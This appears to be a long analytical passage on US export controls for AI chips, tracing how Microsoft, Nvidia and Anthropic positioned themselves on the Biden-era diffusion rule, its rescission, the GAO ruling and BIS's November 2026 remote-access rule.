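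Supporters of caps could reply that counting chips is easier than monitoring how they are used. An owner can switch chips from running models to training them, and BIS might learn of it only afterwards. Microsoft's 2023 idea of reporting large training runs would have helped with this, but Smith did not repeat it in February 2025. Caps would also have limited how far a Tier Two country could go beyond 10^26, which mattered more as the leading laboratories used more computing power. Smith proposed no such limit and relied on companies to keep their biggest clusters at home.

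### Who can meet the conditions

A rule with strict security conditions and no caps would have suited Microsoft very well. Guards, audits, staff screening and twice-yearly reports cost a large operator less per chip than a small one. Microsoft also had experience of getting through the licensing process. It wrote in November 2025 that it had been one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE under Biden, in large part because of its "substantial work" on the security conditions.

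Smith's proposal would also have helped some smaller American cloud companies, because the percentage limits left them the least room to expand abroad. But it might have hurt small buyers in Tier Two. The rule exempted small orders from the security conditions imposed on operators. Smith wanted to avoid shipments to companies that did not meet the standards, and he did not say whether he would keep the exemption.

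In 2023 Microsoft tried to answer the suspicion that it wanted to shut out competitors. It wrote that an operator would not have to be a giant cloud company to get a licence, and that developers could qualify with their own data centres. But its plan offered smaller operators no help with the cost.

### From the Senate to the Emirates

The political mood had changed by the Senate hearing in May 2025. Axios (2025) reported that the witnesses, including Altman and Smith, pressed for minimal regulation, two years after Altman had asked for more. Smith's written testimony no longer mentioned licences for data centres or a duty to know cloud customers. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by welcoming President Trump's plan to rescind the diffusion rule. Smith still told the senators that the government should keep the security standards and drop the caps.

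Smith was less absolute in his written answers after the hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He called the rule's security standards "robust" and sensible, and he rejected the tiers. But he objected to certain quantity limits only "absent a universal license". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means that Microsoft could accept limits on other companies if an approved operator could get a single licence exempting it from them. UVEU status had offered something close to this, but with percentage limits.

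In July Smith warned against new export controls and suggested that the administration expand or repeat the AI agreement it had announced with the UAE in May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). In September the Commerce Department approved new licences for Microsoft to ship chips to the UAE.

Microsoft gave the quantities in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. It had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under the Biden licences, and the new licences allowed the equivalent of another 60,400, in the form of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the new licences covered about 300 million TPP, equivalent to about 19,000 H100s.

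These shipments would have fitted under the caps. They came to 38% of what the rule would have let the UAE receive over three years, and only those earlier chips that Microsoft shipped after 2024 would have counted. If Microsoft had instead become a UVEU holder, all its chips in the UAE would have stayed within the 7% limit as long as it owned the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s worldwide, which a company spending $80 billion a year very probably did. But Microsoft called the approval a "first step" (Semafor, *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*), and other companies were also sending chips. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported in October that Washington had approved several billion dollars' worth for Oracle and other American customers.

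Smith told Semafor that plentiful, cheap electricity made the UAE attractive for data centres. Biden's officials had worried that cheap power would draw AI infrastructure abroad, as it was now doing. However, Microsoft said it was using the chips to run AI models for customers and did not mention training frontier models there.

In the UAE, Microsoft also agreed to security conditions like the rule's. When it invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati state-backed AI company, the two firms signed a binding agreement to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft said it had consulted the US and UAE governments and members of Congress from both parties while drafting it. The agreement is good evidence that Microsoft was willing to accept such conditions for a market it badly wanted. It is weaker evidence that the conditions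 work, since Microsoft published no audit results with its account.

The UAE licences did not give customers the predictability Smith had asked for. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) points out that Trump had said the most advanced chips would not leave the United States. BIS never enforced the country caps, but it had at least published them and set them three years ahead. Under the new approach, a customer in Abu Dhabi depended on an agreement between two governments and on licences that Washington could grant or refuse one at a time.

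### The GAIN AI Act and 2026

In autumn 2025, Microsoft supported a different kind of limit on chip sales, the GAIN AI Act. The act would require chipmakers to meet American demand before selling advanced chips to China and other embargoed markets, according to investingLive (2025). The Senate passed it in October as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of its sponsors, said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren* that it would keep American small businesses and startups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

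Microsoft backed the bill publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Both companies had a commercial interest in the bill because they buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* says large cloud companies want preferential access to them. The bill's corporate supporters also favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, which investingLive says would make it easier for them to operate around the world.

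Smith had always supported keeping advanced chips from adversaries, so backing a bill aimed at China was consistent with his earlier position. But the bill's test was whether American buyers were still waiting for chips, regardless of how secure the foreign buyer was. In February Smith had opposed caps partly because they would interfere with "a well-functioning economic market", and a rule that puts American buyers first also interferes with the market. The exemption for trusted companies fits better with what he had told the Senate about a universal licence.

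By July 2026, after the government made abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith said that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026). He had made a similar argument about the caps in 2025, saying that companies and their customers need to know what they will be allowed to buy.

BIS's November 2026 rule gave companies like Microsoft much of the exemption they had wanted. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement does not cover shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Smith's February 2025 list of friends included Indonesia and Singapore.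 If Microsoft qualifies, it can keep supplying its own data centres in both countries without this licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

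## Nvidia's objections, the lobbying and the repeal

Nvidia attacked the AI diffusion rule on the day BIS issued it, in a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass" and said it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He complained that officials had drafted it in secret, and said it would give them control over how American chips, computers and even software were designed and sold around the world.

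Finkle did not name any control that Nvidia would accept in place of the rule. He praised the first Trump administration twice and looked forward to "a return to policies" that would strengthen American leadership. The inauguration was a week away, and he was probably writing more for the next administration than for the one that had issued the rule.

Nvidia also had less to gain than the cloud companies from any compromise. Oracle or Microsoft could have expanded abroad as an approved operator, but Nvidia also sold to the smaller buyers that the country caps would have restricted. Nvidia's immediate loss may have been modest, since its newest chips were scarce in early 2025 and it could have sold many of them elsewhere.

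### Did the rule reach gaming PCs?

Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". A few gaming cards were powerful enough to fall under BIS's main control on AI chips, which starts at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which cost about $1,600 when it went on sale in 2022, has a TPP of roughly 5,300, a third of the H100's.

But the rule had an exception for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. A shop in Warsaw could have kept importing RTX 4090s without a licence, and they would not have counted towards Poland's cap. Nvidia would have struggled to argue that the exception did not cover its gaming cards, because its own software licence for them forbids most data-centre use.

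Finkle may have meant only that gaming cards and data-centre chips share much of their design. They do, but the rule did not restrict chips for that reason. His sentence could be defended as literally true of the most expensive cards, but it was misleading about what would happen to people who bought them.

His complaint that the rule lacked "proper legislative review" was also weak, because the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets the Commerce Department decide which exports need a licence. The lack of consultation was a fairer complaint, since BIS had asked for comments only after issuing the rule.

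### Jensen Huang and Nvidia's later positions

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Washington on 30 April 2025 that the government should speed up the spread of American AI technology around the world, and that China was close behind. Three weeks later, at a trade show in Taipei, he called US chip controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years.

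The fall in market share is little evidence of the diffusion rule's effects, because the earlier controls on China had caused much of it and BIS never enforced the caps on other countries. Huang's figures do support the narrower point that Chinese companies will buy Chinese chips when they cannot get Nvidia's, but they don't show whether Chinese manufacturers could also have supplied Malaysia or Brazil.

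Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 it said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the act would therefore solve a problem that did not exist. In December Huang called the act even more harmful than the diffusion rule, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill that month.

Nvidia's position on location checks was less absolute. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require them on exported AI chips. In August Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued against building "kill switches" and back doors into chips, saying hackers could exploit them. By December Nvidia had developed software that could show a data-centre operator where its chips were, but the software was optional and smugglers would presumably not install it.

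### Who lobbied, and when

Trade associations objected first. On 7 January 2025 Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Microsoft, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her not to issue the rule. On 13 January the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, complained that the government was rushing out a major change days before a new president took office.

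Huang met President Trump at the White House on 31 January. Glueck published his last post on the rule on 4 February, and Smith published his on 27 February. In April seven Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker, asked Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule. They warned that American companies were losing investments and foreign partners because of it. Like Glueck and Smith, they thought buyers would turn to China.

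Lobbying disclosures add little to this because companies must report how much they spend and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for. Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, compared with about $10 million for Microsoft, so it entered the dispute with a small operation in Washington. Its chief executive's access to the president probably mattered more than that operation.

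The formal comments can't have counted for much either. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives 15 May as the deadline for sending them to docket BIS-2025-0001, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule. Any comments sent after that can't have affected the decision.

### Anthropic's support for the rule

On 30 April 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, recommended that the Commerce Department keep the rule and tighten part of it. Its post about the recommendations, *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), argues that access to chips was one of the main advantages American laboratories had over Chinese ones.

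Anthropic wanted to let Tier Two countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. It also wanted to lower the limit on small orders that were exempt from licensing. A smuggler who controlled several apparently unrelated companies could have used that exemption to collect thousands of H100s. Finally, Anthropic asked for more money for enforcement, as Smith had.

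These proposals would have done Anthropic little harm, because it rents computing power rather than selling chips, and the controls would have hurt its Chinese competitors most. That does not make the argument about small orders wrong, and no opponent answered it in detail.

Nvidia replied by mocking the evidence. Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid chips in false baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, and an Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales". Chinese customs officers did stop a woman with a false baby bump in 2022, but she was carrying ordinary processors, not AI chips. Nvidia was right that nobody could supply a large data centre this way. Anthropic's broader claim about smuggling has held up better. In December 2026 Huang told senators that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia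 CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS announced the end of the rule in a press release. The main reasons it gave were that the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and that it had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a later decision by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, quotes BIS as calling the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS promised a replacement but did not describe it.

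BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day:

- It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. BIS at first applied this to use "anywhere in the world" and softened the wording within days.
- It warned chip sellers and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would use American chips to train AI models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence.
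- It listed warning signs of diversion and the checks that companies should make on new customers.

The Huawei warning addressed Glueck's fear of Chinese competition more directly than a repeal could, because a Malaysian company that bought Ascend chips now faced a legal risk. Nvidia and Oracle had got rid of the limits on quantity, but the second warning kept BIS involved in what cloud customers did.

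### What brought the rule down

BIS's reasons for the repeal closely resembled the companies' complaints. Its press release included Smith's objection to the second tier and Glueck's objection to the rule's burden. Foreign governments had also objected to the second tier. On the day BIS issued the rule, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that it treated EU members differently from one another. The rule had put ten of them in Tier One and seventeen in Tier Two.

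The timing suggests that the administration's interest in Gulf chip deals also contributed to the repeal. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, and Nvidia announced that day that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Reuters reported the same week that a preliminary agreement with the UAE would allow it up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Even if each chip had been no more powerful than an H100, one year's supply would have been ten times the rule's three-year cap for the UAE. Approved operators could have exceeded that cap, but their own limits would still have obstructed a plan that large.

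Company pressure alone did not decide export policy. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China within the earlier limits, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. That defeat on China makes it unlikely that the company dictated policy on Malaysia the same spring.

Reuters reported on 29 April that officials were also considering alternatives to repeal, including replacing the tiers with agreements between governments and lowering the small-order limit to about 500 H100s. The agreements suited the Gulf deals, and the lower limit was close to what Anthropic was about to ask for. The best explanation is that the new administration wanted to bargain with each country separately and saw the tiers as an obstacle. The companies made it easier to drop the whole framework and gave officials ready-made reasons for doing so.

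### Unenforced but still law

BIS issued a press release about rescinding the diffusion rule, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation. The GAO found that BIS had published two versions of the release, saying on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The Commerce Department later explained that it had only begun the process.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 19 November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send every new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and gives them a fast way to reject it. The Commerce Department had not thought it necessary to send Congress the announcement, which was a press release.

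The GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that BIS should have submitted to Congress the order not to enforce the rule. The order was final, because BIS had sought no comments on it and had set up no process for revising it. It also applied to every exporter and suspended their duties in practice. The repeal planned in the same announcement was not yet a final decision, so Congress had nothing to review.

The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, and cited a court case about when companies may sue an agency. The GAO replied that Congress's right to review rules does not depend on a company's right to sue, and found that the announcement ending the diffusion rule's enforcement had skipped a review required by law. Finkle had earlier complained that the rule itself lacked legislative review.

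The decision confirmed that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect a year after most people had stopped thinking about it, but it did not require BIS to enforce the rule. Pillsbury says companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. An exporter of model weights, for instance, had to decide whether to rely on a press release while the licence requirement stayed in the regulations.

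BIS had meanwhile tried to write a replacement. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, four weeks after the Commerce Department answered the GAO. BIS withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The post adds that, according to the government's official agenda, BIS meant to rescind only "portions" of the diffusion rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exports. BIS gave no public reason for the withdrawal.

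### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50). Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule". The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the basis for the country caps. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also removed 4E091, the control on model weights, but kept some of the 2025 rule. Chips made abroad with American technology remain under US control wherever they go, and an exception for chip manufacturing remains in place. BIS also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements, which cover a shorter list of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

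The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the new rule itself. It credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The government again skipped consultation before issuing the rule (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

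The most important new control is the licence requirement for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies from China or another Tier Three country. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. BIS decides applications case by case.

The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is low. Running at 35% of their peak speed, those chips would take about twelve years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the diffusion rule began to control a model. The new control covers running models as well as training them. In 2025 BIS had expressly allowed cloud companies to rent out chips for inference, but now a Chinese bank that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for a customer-service model can trigger the licence requirement.

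Morrison Foerster explains how BIS tried to close obvious loopholes. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among linked sites. An operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

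BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media user. The same chips can often train other models, so the exemption will work only to the extent that the operator knows what its customer is doing.

The control also narrows a position on cloud computing that BIS took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under that position, a data centre could rent American chips to a Chinese company even where a seller could not have shipped them. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new statements about the legality of those earlier rentals contestable, which suggests operators may dispute them.

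The second new control requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It has no cap, so a Malaysian company may receive as many chips as BIS will license. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and further controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

The exclusion for American companies also covers data centres that their foreign subsidiaries run, and Stan says the required reports are monthly. Oracle can now send chips to its Malaysian project without a numerical limit if it meets these conditions. American companies are still subject to the control on rented computing power, so Oracle's chips need a licence if its Malaysian data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

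The rule appeared a few days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the data-centre company suspected of giving Chinese firms access to American chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links his departure to greater concern about such access. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but the idea predated it. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and lawyers at Wiley called the rule "long-awaited". Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

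### How the companies responded

Nvidia responded by telling manufacturers to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November relayed in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, told customers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the halt covers American buyers, Nvidia is being more cautious than the rule requires, perhaps because of the attention on its sales to Megaspeed. Johnson mentions reports that these sales totalled $12 billion.

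Neither Oracle nor Microsoft appears to have commented publicly on the rule in its first two weeks. Before the rule, Glueck had attacked remote-access controls in June, and Smith had complained in July about regulation without transparent rules. A rule that two other parts of the government wrote for BIS is unlikely to have reassured Smith.
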